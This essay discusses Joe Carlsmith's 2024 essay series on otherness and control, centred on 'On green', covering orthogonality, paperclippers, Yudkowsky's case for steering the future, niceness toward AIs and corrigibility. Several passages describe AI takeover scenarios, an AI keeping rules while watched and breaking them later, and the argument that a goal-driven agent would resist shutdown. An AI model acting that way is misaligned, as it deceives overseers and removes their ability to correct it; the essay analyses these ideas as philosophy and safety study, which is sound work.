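# Yin, yang and the critique of total control in Joe Carlsmith's "On green"

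## Carlsmith's essays, yin and yang, and gentleness toward other minds

*Otherness and control in the age of AGI* is a series of ten essays that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published between January and June 2024. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match or exceed people at almost any mental task. Carlsmith discusses two old questions that he expects AGI to raise in new ways: how agents with different values should treat one another, and how much of the future anyone should try to control.

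The background to Carlsmith's essays is a debate about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two writers who did most to popularise the worry, argued that a powerful AI with the wrong goals might kill or disempower everyone. Carlsmith takes that danger seriously and says their framing has had a lasting influence on him. But he is troubled that some of the philosophy around it can push a person from fearing one dangerous machine toward wanting to control nearly everything.

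Carlsmith was working on AI risk professionally when he wrote the essays, in which he asked how far anyone may shape another mind's values. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recounts that he joined Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, full-time at the start of 2019 and came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities. He left at the end of October 2025 for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, where he now does some of that shaping himself. In a Yale Law School talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), he says that he helped write Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for the model.

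The first essay, *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, came out on 2 January 2024, and the third, *When yang goes wrong*, six days later. *On green*, the eighth, followed on 21 March. By then Carlsmith had written several essays about what he calls deep atheism, a fundamental mistrust of both nature and intelligence, and about the craving for control it can produce. The tenth essay returns to the subject and acknowledges the merits of control.

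Speaking to a Stanford class in October 2024, Carlsmith called the series "less of a linear argument" than an attempt to make people sensitive to the abstractions underneath a conversation, and he suspected that even those who had read all of it might not know what it was about. In the series introduction, he warns that most of his discussion concerns Yudkowsky's philosophy, and that a person can reject that philosophy entirely and still not want AI to kill everyone. Fundamentalist Christians and solipsists can care about this too. Whether AI will kill everyone is a technical and empirical question, and he thinks philosophy can distract from it.

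### Yin, yang and the five colours

In these essays, yang is active (doing, shaping, controlling) and yin is receptive (listening, accepting, letting go). Carlsmith says in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the second essay, that he took the words from Wikipedia's account of Chinese cosmology and from reading the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, and he calls his usage "somewhat stipulative". He drops the traditional associations with temperature and with light and dark, and he mentions but sets aside the one with masculine and feminine.

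Yin in this sense includes bowing, resting and receiving as well as sitting still. Carlsmith ties all of these to trust, because a person who lets go leaves the outcome to something else. He also finds yin in how rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky's writings, hope to form their beliefs. They try to let the evidence shape their view of the world, and even a slight push toward a preferred answer would spoil the result. This receptivity takes some courage, since the truth may be horrible.

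Carlsmith's borrowing of yin and yang has drawbacks. Traditional yin and yang are relative, so the same young man is yang beside his sister and yin beside his father. They also work together in a single act. Robin R. Wang, who wrote a 2012 book on the subject, describes a kind of charioteering in which the driver responds to disturbances (yang) while attending to hidden forces (yin). Carlsmith's versions are closer to two ends of a scale, so his readers may ask which of the two an action is, where the older scheme would look for both. His colours may also confuse readers. In the familiar circular symbol, as Jennifer Lundin Ritchie (2012) describes it, the black teardrop is yin and the white one is yang. In Carlsmith's colour scheme, black is the colour of power, which puts it on the side of yang, so anyone who has the symbol in mind must swap the two. One commenter under *On green* found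 the terms confusing and got no help from Wikipedia, then found the explanation in the second essay.

Carlsmith also uses the pair to define the Other as whatever lies beyond the self and outside its control. He suggests that if the self is the will, the Other begins where the will's control ends. Nature is an Other, and so is a friend, an animal or an AI. The largest Other is reality as a whole, which he calls the Real or, without claiming that a deity exists, God. He notices that Yudkowsky comes close to defining reality in the same way. Yudkowsky calls whatever determines his predictions "beliefs" and whatever determines the results "reality", and he needs two names because the results sometimes surprise him. Carlsmith's Other is something that pushes back and also "the thing you love", which is unrelated to the sense in which a dominant group "others" the people it excludes.

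*On green* adds a second borrowed scheme, the five colours of the trading-card game Magic: The Gathering. Carlsmith does not play. He learned the colours from Duncan Sabien, who in turn credits Mark Rosewater, one of the game's designers, and who gives each colour a goal, a default strategy for reaching it, and a set of quarrels and agreements with the others. Carlsmith's version is cruder:

- White is morality.
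- Blue is knowledge.
- Black is power.
- Red is passion.
- Green is nature and a certain kind of yin. He has no single word for it, and much of the essay goes into looking for what the word would mean.

Carlsmith treats the colours as names for the energies that tend to move people. The scheme has little support as psychology, and the only evidence he offers is that it stuck in his head when Myers-Briggs and the enneagram did not. If the scheme is useful, it is because it makes one neglected outlook easier to talk about.

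### Orthogonality and the paperclipper

Orthogonality is the thesis that an agent can be highly intelligent and have almost any goals, so intelligence does not guarantee goodness. Carlsmith illustrates it with a chess engine. However much its makers improve it, the engine will keep playing chess and never decide that it ought to help the meek.

He also gives a more mechanical version. Suppose that having values consists of having a classifier, a component that sorts states of the world into kinds, and a connection from that classifier to behaviour. The connection would work equally well whatever the classifier picked out, so a builder could in principle make an agent that pursued anything. Careful reflection would not make such agents' values converge. Someone who starts out caring about people may come to wonder whether it matters how far away they live, while an agent that starts out caring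 about paperclips would wonder whether some oddly bent piece of metal counts as one. Mathematics is different, because most people expect advanced aliens to agree with us about it.

Some moral realists, who believe in moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone wants, would say that a clever enough AI will discover what is good, just as it would discover mathematical truths. Carlsmith doubts that many of them would rely on this much. Realists often accept that an agent can know what is good without being motivated by it, like a person who agrees that she should give her money away but keeps it. Such an AI would be no safer than one with no moral knowledge. This seems right, so the practical half of the thesis does not depend on settling whether moral facts exist. The chess engine example supports the thesis less than it seems to, though, because a chess engine never reflects on anything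 and so cannot show where reflection leads.

The paperclipper, or Clippy, is the stock example of such an agent: an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips because nothing else matters to it. In his lecture, Carlsmith asks the audience to think of every possible arrangement of the matter in the room. A few would be good, such as happy people, and a few would be bad, such as people in pain. The vast majority would be neither, and paperclips stand for that majority. An AI that steered the world toward a randomly chosen goal would most likely fill it with something pointless, without any malice. He admits that this is a hazy intuition. Orthogonality establishes only that an intelligent agent could have such goals, and how likely any real training method is to produce one is a separate question.

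### The octopus and the bear

*Gentleness and the artificial Other* opens with the shortest case for AI risk that Carlsmith knows. AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. He also says that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He admits that the logic isn't tight and notes an obvious difference: people get to build this species. He accepts the fear, but regrets that this picture presents a new kind of mind only as a possible threat, when meeting one would also be incredible.

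Carlsmith finds an example of a better meeting in the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*. Craig Foster, a burned-out filmmaker, dives every day into a kelp forest off South Africa and finds an octopus. She is wary, but one day he floats outside her den and moves his hand slightly toward her, and she reaches out and touches it. Later she rides on his hand and sits on his chest while he strokes her. She lives for only about a year, and Foster is there when she dies. Carlsmith admires how gently Foster seeks an encounter with something very strange, letting the octopus set the pace.

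Carlsmith had felt a little of this with machines. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, made him want to ask, gently, "what are you?" So did Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, in the short period before the company tamed it. These were early systems, and his remark that such models do not talk "in the normal sense" also dates from that time. His account of two mistakes people make about these systems has held up better. One is to take the machine for a person, as many thought the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had done when he declared the company's chatbot sentient. The other is to correct that mistake by saying that the thing is "just" statistics, or "just" software, as though this made it as familiar as a calculator. Carlsmith hears more boredom than argument in that "just", since knowing that the system is not like a human still leaves open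 the question of what it is like.

This is why Carlsmith wants "fellow creature" available as a description of AIs, alongside "tool" and "competitor". He says "tool" and "competitor" call up power and fear, while "fellow creature" more readily calls up care, respect and curiosity. He means the term to apply before anyone has worked out whether an AI is sentient or is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count for their own sake. It describes a way of approaching something one does not yet understand, and no particular rights follow from it.

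Carlsmith then turns to Timothy Treadwell, the subject of Werner Herzog's documentary *Grizzly Man*. Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in an Alaskan national park, filming them up close, petting them and telling the camera he would die for them. He refused to carry bear mace or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site thought Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in costumes.

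Carlsmith does not fault Treadwell for loving the bears. He considers bears fellow creatures and strong candidates for moral patients, "even if they do not bow back". Treadwell's mistake was to count on them to do so. Carlsmith feels the pull of that expectation himself. When he imagines aliens, or AIs with values very unlike his own, he feels "a seed of sympathy" just because they too were thrown into a world they did not make, but he doubts that this is enough for a bond.

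The two films are weak evidence about AI. Carlsmith says Foster could safely be gentle with the octopus because he was much the stronger party, so their relationship shows little about how to approach something stronger. For that Carlsmith turns to *Arrival*, in which scientists hold up a whiteboard to powerful aliens and get an answer in ink, but *Arrival* is fiction. The remaining example is Treadwell, who could have taken modest precautions, bear spray and a fence, without loving the bears any less. Care and caution may be harder to combine with AIs, because the precautions (retraining a system, confining it, shutting it down) act on the system that might deserve the care.

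Herzog drew a harsher lesson. He saw no kinship or mercy in the bears' faces, only "the overwhelming indifference of nature" and a half-bored interest in food. Carlsmith thinks this goes too far, and that people who worry about AI often make the same mistake when they talk about paperclippers as though a factory were going to kill everyone. It might be like that, but whether something will kill you and whether it has an inner life are separate questions. Enemy soldiers have fears and anxious mothers, and a country may still have to fight them. Carlsmith wants people to keep both facts in mind and to "see neither side too late".

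AIs will also be much harder to read than bears. Carlsmith reverses the bear-costume remark, writing that AIs will be the ones in costume, since their makers train them to seem human and they may have their own reasons to appear more sentient, or more attached to us, than they are. They could be funny and gracious, with perfect manners, and know a person better than any friend does. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which Carlsmith later helped to write, discusses the model in terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom", on the grounds that a system that learned from human text will probably reason with human concepts anyway, and that some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging. Those may be good reasons, but they also mean that such a model's warmth is partly intended by its makers, and so is weak evidence about what, if anything, lies behind it.

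Treadwell trusted the bears, and he also believed that nature as a whole was good and in harmony. Herzog wanted to undermine both beliefs. He explains, over footage of a bear cub's severed arm, that male bears sometimes kill cubs so that the mothers will be ready to mate again. He concludes that the common denominator of the universe is "chaos, hostility, and murder". Carlsmith's second essay starts from that thought.

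## How distrust of nature leads toward total control, and what niceness asks instead

Many atheists reject only an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God, which Carlsmith calls shallow atheism. Deep atheists also mistrust nature and intelligence, and their mistrust can extend to tradition, parents and institutions. Carlsmith's main example of a deep atheist is Yudkowsky, whose version of the case for control is the easiest to follow.

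### From an indifferent world to a hand on the wheel

If a perfect God had made everything, whatever exists would be good at some level, even where people could not see how. Without that God, a person needs some reason to think that a given thing is good. In Carlsmith's analogy, someone who cares about sandcastles should not expect to find one after shaking a box of sand. He says this is far from a rigorous argument, because it depends on what a person values. Someone who wanted only the absence of suffering would be content with nearly every arrangement of the sand. The argument also concerns only what to expect before looking.

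Nature seems crueler the more closely we look at it. Some wasps, which troubled Darwin, lay their eggs inside living caterpillars, and the larvae eat their way out. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Human freedom, which theologians often blame for evil, does not explain the suffering of animals that burned in forest fires millions of years ago. One of Yudkowsky's examples is shaky. He wrote that when the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles for small populations, the adults took to eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith checked the paper Yudkowsky cited and found that it reported less of this cannibalism in those beetles than in the control group and did not mention female larvae. The argument doesn't depend on this example, because there is plenty of other cruelty in nature.

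If orthogonality is true, an agent can be intelligent without having good goals, so trust has to rest on the goals themselves. Evolution wasn't aimed at goodness, but it happened to produce creatures who care about love, friendship and pleasure, and Yudkowsky trusts those values.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky concludes that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system that inherits human morals in detail shapes it. He expects cosmopolitan readers to object that a galaxy of alien beings could pursue its own goals well without ours. He would welcome such a galaxy, and he pictures a good future as one with strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand. But he argues that wanting such a future is a human value, which an AI that only wants to make paperclips does not share. Improving on human morals also requires a standard of improvement, which he thinks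 exists only in human brains. If human values lose all influence, nothing will work to bring about the future he hopes for, so he thinks humans cannot "let go of the steering wheel".

This is a good answer to the charge of narrow-mindedness. Yudkowsky's wider distrust is harder to defend, because it conflates two claims that Carlsmith separates. Yudkowsky writes, "You are not safe. Ever." In one sense every honest inquirer has to agree, since nobody can rule out a possibility just because it would be horrible. But it doesn't follow that any particular thing is untrustworthy. An honest inquirer could examine her parents' record, find that they are sane and that she is in little danger, and relax.

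Whether she should keep checking on them depends partly on the resources it takes. Carlsmith cites Kaj Sotala's point that the bare possibility of danger does not justify using resources on vigilance. The answer also depends on whether she would judge better than they do. Yudkowsky, who lost trust in his Orthodox Jewish parents, thinks nobody starts growing as a rationalist until this kind of trust breaks. Carlsmith sees a factual claim here, and he finds Yudkowsky less convincing on the incompetence of human institutions than on death. He also observes that one way to have no parents is to decide that everyone else is a child by comparison.

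### The Gardener and the risk of a Stalin

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander, extends the distrust of nature to competition. Moloch is his name for what happens when competitors cannot coordinate. He imagines rats that arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to forage loses fewer members in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. No rat could have prevented this alone, though any of them could see it was bad. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races and sweatshops.

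In his account, four things currently hold the process back: resources are plentiful, bodies have limits, companies have to satisfy customers and workers, and governments can enforce agreements. He expects technology to weaken all four. A single well-run society could not protect itself through isolation, because its neighbours would keep competing with it. The only solution he sees is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", by which he means a superintelligent AI on humanity's side.

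Alexander writes that with perfect central coordination "you risk Stalin", and that without any central authority everyone stays caught in the traps. He calls this a really hard problem, but he ends the essay by choosing the Gardener. In *When yang goes wrong*, Carlsmith concludes that Alexander is willing to run much of the risk of a Stalin, and that Yudkowsky often seems willing too. Yudkowsky thinks someone must use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He says he does not advocate this and offers it only as a rough measure of the power required. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do.

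Even Stalin would have been a poor Gardener, because real dictators depend on generals and officials who might replace them. Alexander defends absolute rule on the grounds that a monarch has already won every competition and so stands outside them all. That would be true only of a ruler whom nobody could replace, and nobody could correct such a ruler if that ruler had the wrong values. Carlsmith still supports some government limits on technology. He thinks it should be illegal to build bioweapons in a basement, and that if the same reasoning applies to AI, people should accept that too.

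Carlsmith is interested in how naturally deep atheism leads to the Gardener. In his simplified picture, an agent consists of a heart (its values) and some amount of power. A person ordinarily has good reasons not to seize control. She may be ignorant, or Abraham Lincoln may be wiser than she is. But Yudkowsky and others expect future minds to be able to raise their own intelligence enormously while keeping their values. If she and Lincoln both did that, only their hearts would differ, and she would probably trust her own.

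The paperclipper reasons in the same way. People call it voracious because it wants all the resources for its own purposes, but in this picture so does nearly every capable agent. Yudkowsky says he wants to "eat the galaxies" too, to fill them with conscious life that looks around in wonder. The only complaint left against the AI is that it has the wrong goals and took the resources first. Carlsmith agrees that this is a serious complaint, since conscious life is better than paperclips. But he thinks the picture leaves out what people have learned from the history of tyranny, which is to be suspicious of someone seeking power even before they know what he wants it for. Carlsmith also allows for a less flattering explanation of this suspicion, one Nietzsche suspected, that people mostly dislike power when somebody else has it.

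Carlsmith cautions that he is describing a simplified version of Yudkowsky's view, and that Yudkowsky accepts that good people put ethical limits on their own pursuit of power. Carlsmith shares the worry about AI, but he considers the claim that smart agents strongly converge on dangerous power-seeking "one of the weaker bits" of the AI-risk story, and the chance that it is false gives him hope. An agent that is quickly satisfied, or that doesn't care what happens after next year, gains little from ruling the universe. Being willing to accept power when it has no drawbacks, ethical or otherwise, is also very different from trying to become dictator. The symmetry with the paperclipper therefore holds only for people and AIs that resemble the simplified picture.

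### How other people become paperclippers

The distrust can spread further, because Yudkowsky believes that human values are fragile as well as rare. In *Value is Fragile* he imagines a mind that has almost all of them but cannot get bored, so it replays a single ideal experience forever. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery or love without caring whether it had discovered or loved anything. A third might make real discoveries but lack the consciousness to enjoy them.

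In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind these cases. The nearest he finds is a form of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Let U be the true value of an outcome and V a slightly wrong version of it. Among familiar outcomes the two rise and fall together, so a choice that scores well on V usually scores well on U. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger space and picks whatever scores highest on V. Suppose that U and V no longer go together out there. Then a maximal V tells us nothing about U, and the expected result is only the average over all possible outcomes:

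E[U | V is at its maximum] = E[U]

Anyone who thinks a random arrangement of matter is worthless should expect a worthless future. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, because it needs to explain when and why U and V diverge, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that they do. He also cites Katja Grace, who points out that Yudkowsky's examples of slightly wrong values are wrong in rather specific ways. A mind that never gets bored is missing an entire value, but one that gets bored a little less easily than we do might make a perfectly good world.

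But the argument applies to humans too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine. If they still thought so after careful reflection, they would be paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standard. Alexander compares moral systems to train lines around San Francisco that share a stretch of track and then end up on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious moralists both approve of giving to charity, but at the extreme, the utilitarians would fill the universe with "rats on heroin" and the moralists would have everyone singing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes. Utilitarians also differ among themselves, since classical utilitarians want as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering, would end with an empty universe.

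Carlsmith calls the idea that everyone would agree after enough reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Without it, a person may decide that nobody else can be trusted with the future, since nobody else has exactly her values. Her own values may change by next year, so the only safe dictator is herself at this moment. Carlsmith says that "this isn't Yudkowsky's view". He also thinks that a great many people, given absolute power, would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. He is describing where the premises tend to lead, and changing any of several premises would weaken that tendency.

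Small differences in values may do less damage than the argument implies, in which case some imperfect AIs may be less dangerous too. Another possible response is to stop asking which single agent should rule. Carlsmith points out that people have never had identical values and live together partly through laws, incentives and checks on one another's power. On this view, AI alignment has a lot to do with the balance of power. He warns against taking much comfort from this, because a crowd of AIs that want staples and thumbtacks might avoid having a dictator and still leave humans dead and nothing good in their place. Good values need enough power behind them to be protected, but that is much less than total control.

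A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the fear that every powerful newcomer with different values makes things worse for those already here. If that were true, the reader argued, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us. Yet the reader doubts that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even with a larger share of the power. The same might hold if most of the newcomers were AIs at about the human level, provided they were not warlike and did not band together against humans. This is a strong reply to the general principle, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which AIs are so much stronger that humans have almost nothing to trade. The reader accepts that the details matter a lot.

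### What niceness asks

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) looks for a difference between people and paperclippers that does not depend on what each would build. He starts with total utilitarianism, which judges a world only by the sum of happiness in it. Human bodies produce happiness inefficiently, so a utilitarian with enough power would, at least in theory, replace everyone with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Valuing beauty or fun instead of pleasure would not help, because existing people are unlikely to be the best possible arrangement of matter for producing those either. Anyone whose ethic only ranks arrangements of matter will want the better arrangement and will treat the people in the way as material.

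Most people would not act like this, as Yudkowsky illustrated in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by aliens who move extremely slowly. The aliens have something like factory farming, and they want their society to be very different from the one Fridman would choose. This puts Fridman in the AI's position, with different values from the beings around him and enough power to defeat them. Yudkowsky supposes that Fridman wouldn't slaughter the aliens on his way out, because he is "nice", and Fridman eventually agrees. Niceness here cannot mean having a better plan for the aliens' atoms, since such a plan would be a reason to take the atoms.

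Carlsmith thinks a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. The aliens do not want to die, and that is already a reason not to kill them, though other reasons could outweigh it. There is some yin in this, because the agent lets others influence what it does. Carlsmith does not want to satisfy every preference equally, which would mean counting a sadist's. He asks for a good deal less:

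- not killing or enslaving others
- treating them with respect
- helping them on their own terms where this is cheap

Yudkowsky thinks niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and will not appear by default in AIs. Carlsmith says "maybe so" and asks how humans should behave either way.

The factory farms give Fridman a reason to interfere that has nothing to do with efficiency, so Carlsmith removes them. He imagines peaceful aliens who do not suffer, feel little happiness and spend everything they have on paperclips. He thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, perhaps by moving to another planet. Carlsmith would still cross a boundary to stop serious harm, just as the law does not let parents torture a child at home. He objects to crossing one merely because the neighbours could use their resources better.

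Carlsmith's fullest test case is a human sect whose members love paperclips. They obey the law, treat others kindly and fill their garages and warehouses with boxes of paperclips. A liberal society tolerates them as it tolerates stamp collectors. Carlsmith then supposes that they are so clever and hard-working that they come to control most of the future's resources through fair trade alone, while everyone else keeps generous space. Although he would consider a universe of paperclips a catastrophic waste, he distinguishes the sect from an invader. People may compete with it for unclaimed resources, but they cannot justify violence against it as self-defence.

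One reader replied that human paperclip enthusiasts would still have friends, heroes and quarrels over the best brand, and that their descendants would probably lose interest. A real paperclipper has none of this, so some of our tolerance for the sect may come from knowing that its members are human. That limits how much we can learn about AIs from the example, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between competing with someone and attacking them.

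Carlsmith applies the point to Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to have a very advanced AI do what living humans would want if they were wiser and better informed, to the extent that their wishes agree. Yudkowsky says the programmers should include all of humanity instead of only themselves, for reasons such as fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks those reasons would plausibly also apply to AIs, if the AIs already share the world with us and their interests matter morally. Anyone who excludes such AIs for having different values has the same reason to exclude many humans.

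### Objections from readers

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the rationalist forum LessWrong, objected in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that sharing power with AIs now could close off options. Humanity's descendants might study ethics for millions of years, discover what is right, and find that most of the universe already belongs to AIs with other aims. Dai argued that it would be better to wait, since people can share power later but may be unable to take it back. Carlsmith replied that the programmers could use the same argument to keep all the power themselves and decide later whether to include everyone else.

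Wei Dai saw two differences. Programmers who refused to share would provoke conflict, because other people would not trust them. They should also distrust themselves, because individuals and small groups have a poor record when they try to settle morality alone, while humanity as a whole has made some progress. He added that Yudkowsky's proposal partly aims to avoid taking power away from people, whereas Carlsmith was discussing whether to give AIs more power. These replies justify caution about permanently handing over large parts of the future, but they don't justify permanently excluding AIs. Wei Dai said he would reconsider if AIs showed they could make real philosophical progress.

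Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks whether respect for boundaries could survive, though he doesn't commit to an answer. He rejects the view that powerful AIs must care only about outcomes, since humans are capable and still care about norms. But an AI that cared only about outcomes might beat one with scruples, because it could keep the rules while others were watching and break them when that helped it. Weapons might also become much cheaper than defences. Cooperation could lose its advantages, because an AI could copy itself, while a person who wants allies has to win them over. Few humans can feign sincerity for years and then betray their friends at the best moment, but an AI might be able to.

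Byrnes also wondered how one AI could prove to another that it had shown its real code. Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom on how humans and AIs might share the world, suggested that the two AIs jointly build a third to carry out their agreement, then hand over their resources to it in small alternating steps. Neither would then need to prove anything about its own code. The proposal is ingenious, but it addresses only one of Byrnes's worries. If it worked, AIs could make reliable bargains with one another, and humans who could not check the third AI themselves might have no part in them.

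Carlsmith had partly anticipated the worry about power. He thinks there may be crucial stages on the way to advanced AI when humans and AIs are roughly matched, and fair terms could then give AIs a reason to cooperate. That would make niceness useful for a while, and Byrnes's doubts are mostly about what comes after. Carlsmith also accepts that niceness is not sufficient for a good future. Everyone could respect property and obey democratic laws in a world from which love, joy and even consciousness had disappeared. To prevent that, someone who cares about those things needs enough power to preserve them. Niceness also gives little guidance on how to treat a forest or a river, which has no preferences to take into account.

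## What "On green" says that control leaves out

### Ogion and the Lord of Dark

Carlsmith's model of a green character in *On green* is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea* who lives in a forest, keeps goats and rarely speaks. He once stopped an earthquake by calming the mountain with his words, but he performs almost no magic, and he lets rain fall where other wizards would turn it away. His apprentice Ged wants to learn spells, but Ogion teaches him about herbs and seedpods. Ged hears the reason later at a school for wizards, where he is taught that the world is in balance and that a wizard should not change even a pebble until he knows what good and evil will follow.

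Le Guin held a version of this view. In a lecture on utopia, she warned that anyone who rebuilds the world risks destroying "what in fact is". She hoped for a society with a modest standard of living, a low and steady birth rate and government by consent. Carlsmith would prefer it to extinction or dystopia, but he thinks people should aim much higher.

Yudkowsky's 2009 story "The Sword of the Good" is close to a reply to Le Guin. In it, a wizard warns the hero that the Lord of Dark will destroy the Equilibrium and rule the world by a single will. The warning is worded so much like Le Guin's that Carlsmith wonders whether Yudkowsky had her wizards in mind. When the hero meets the Lord of Dark, he finds him furious that some people live in castles while others starve in rags. The Lord of Dark thinks wizards talk of balance only when they "don't want to bother". The hero comes to agree and kills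 the wizard who warned him, because the Lord's Spell of Ultimate Power requires a wizard's death. He then holds out a magic sword that kills anyone with bad intentions, and the Lord of Dark touches it and lives. The hero says he still doesn't trust him but doesn't expect to find anyone better, and he waits for the old world to end.

Carlsmith accepts much of the Lord of Dark's complaint about wizards who could stop a plague and don't, and he thinks green often makes people too respectful of the status quo. But he reads the spell as a metaphor for AGI, which makes the ending alarming. The hero kills on command without asking whether there was another way, and he gives unlimited power to someone nobody can hold to account. The sword tests only for intentions, so it would pass a well-meaning ruler who was badly mistaken. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may have wanted readers to be suspicious.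 Yudkowsky urges more caution elsewhere in his fiction, and he now firmly opposes building AGI as fast as possible.

### Green-blindness

Carlsmith uses the term "green-blindness" for being so opposed to green that one cannot see whatever wisdom it has. He worries about it in rationalism and effective altruism, the two communities that had paid the most attention to AI risk when he wrote. He describes rationalism as blue and black, and effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible through evidence and careful reasoning, as white, blue and black. Many people in both communities see reverence for nature as a simple confusion of what is natural with what is good.

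This matters partly because the AI Yudkowsky fears is itself extremely un-green. It has enormous knowledge and power, and it destroys every boundary and tradition on its way to some extreme outcome. Yudkowsky welcomes radical technology, but Carlsmith observes that this fear is a conservative one, that too much will change too fast. He compares the AI to an invasive species. He admits that the comparison is loose, because humans are an invasive species too, and a balanced ecosystem of AIs that each pursued a different kind of office supply would still be a disappointment. The comparison fits the fear that AIs will kill people better than the worry that distant galaxies will go to waste.

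Some research on AI safety can also be read as an attempt to build green into machines:

- A corrigible AI would let people correct it or switch it off.
- A low-impact AI would do its job while disturbing little else.
- An AI that used soft optimization would pursue its goal without pushing it to the limit.

Yudkowsky has largely given up on this work. He calls corrigibility "anti-natural" for an agent that reasons about how to get results. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown, and the same is true of almost any other goal. Researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, looked for a formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it, but did not find one. Yudkowsky compares the task to getting a system that has learned arithmetic to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555, when everything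 else it has learned conflicts with that answer.

Carlsmith grants that the green that people want from AI may not be a coherent thing. He also thinks Yudkowsky makes too much of MIRI's failure, and suggests that a certain kind of philosophy may be keeping people who look for green from finding it. *On green* doesn't settle which of them is right. The coffee argument is about how a machine responds when someone tries to switch it off, and engineers might solve that problem with a machine that respects nothing. A person could also have a deep feeling for green without knowing how to write it as a formula. The connection between green and the shutdown problem gives researchers a reason to take a neglected idea seriously, but they would still have to work out what to build.

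### Green in the terms of other colours

People who distrust green can still make sense of it by translating it into a colour they accept. In blue terms, it is a warning against acting in ignorance. Someone who redesigns an ecosystem to reduce wild animal suffering may make things worse because they don't understand it well enough. "Chesterton's fence", the idea that the status quo often has a reason that is hard to see, expresses the same caution. In white terms, green is a set of moral rules against trampling on others while reshaping nature. In black terms, it is advice not to waste effort on the impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine.

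Carlsmith thinks green includes sensible advice about human ignorance and weakness, but he looks for more in it because Yudkowsky expects AGI to bring a huge increase in knowledge and power. If green were only a reminder of ignorance and weakness, people would need it less as they became wiser and stronger. Carlsmith grants that the need might shrink somewhat, but he doesn't think people with a green outlook would expect it to disappear. Some of them might hold that the very powerful need green's virtues even more, much as Le Guin's wizards believe that a man's path grows narrower as his power grows. This intuition is persuasive only if reading green as advice about ignorance and weakness leaves something out. Carlsmith thinks it leaves out respect, joy and attunement.

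### The redwood and the emissary

Carlsmith imagines someone casually sawing down a giant, ancient redwood for lumber to show what moral rules miss. He considers several possible objections. The forest might contain the next vaccine, but he doubts that people join the Sierra Club for that reason. Other people love the tree, but that doesn't explain why they love it. Many animals depend on the tree, but an argument from their welfare would have to deal with how much wild animals suffer. The tree might also be a moral patient itself. Carlsmith half agrees, since he thinks people shouldn't do whatever they like with it, but he isn't thinking of it as conscious, and talk of its rights seems strained to him. Cutting the tree down still feels wrong even after he discounts these reasons.

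The argument by elimination in *On green* works only if it considers every plausible alternative explanation. One reader would also spare a rare big tree, but only out of the caution that anyone should show before making an irreversible decision about a rare object. He compared felling it to dropping a quest item in a video game. This caution explains much of the intuition without any special respect for the tree. Another reader suggested that green is partly about frugality, so a small group could fell one redwood to build a village without doing anything wrong. On this view, the offence would lie partly in felling the tree casually. But someone who weighs harms and benefits could say nearly the same, since a village is a better use of an ancient tree than a little extra lumber.

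Another of Carlsmith's reasons for respect is that a person's values may not lie entirely inside her head. Her brain moves her muscles, but she can look for guidance in things she has yet to discover, such as her family's past or the tradition that formed her. If so, she may cut herself off from part of what she cares about when she destroys an old thing or treats it purely as a tool. This argument supports respect for traditions better than respect for trees, and it seems to give little reason to respect a complete stranger.

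Someone Carlsmith knows complained that people around Yudkowsky show superintelligences too little respect. These people do respect the power of such minds, in the sense that they take it very seriously. But if an agent is just a set of values plus some amount of power, there is little left to respect once people have assessed its power, considered its moral claims and compared its values with their own. Carlsmith imagines meeting a complete stranger, an emissary from an alien civilisation, many billions of years old, that has fought in interstellar wars and understands reality better than he can imagine. He would be afraid of it and would want to know what it wanted. He would also want to learn its particular history, to hear what it made of humans, and to be open to changing as a result. He has in mind the attitude of a good child, respectful but with a backbone, among adults who may or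 may not be trustworthy.

Anyone should show much of this humility toward a better-informed source, and Carlsmith concedes that a lot of the respect comes from the alien being smarter and more powerful. The distinctive part is the willingness to be judged and changed by the alien. That openness could be valuable if the alien were wise and kind, but a clever manipulator would want it from us too.

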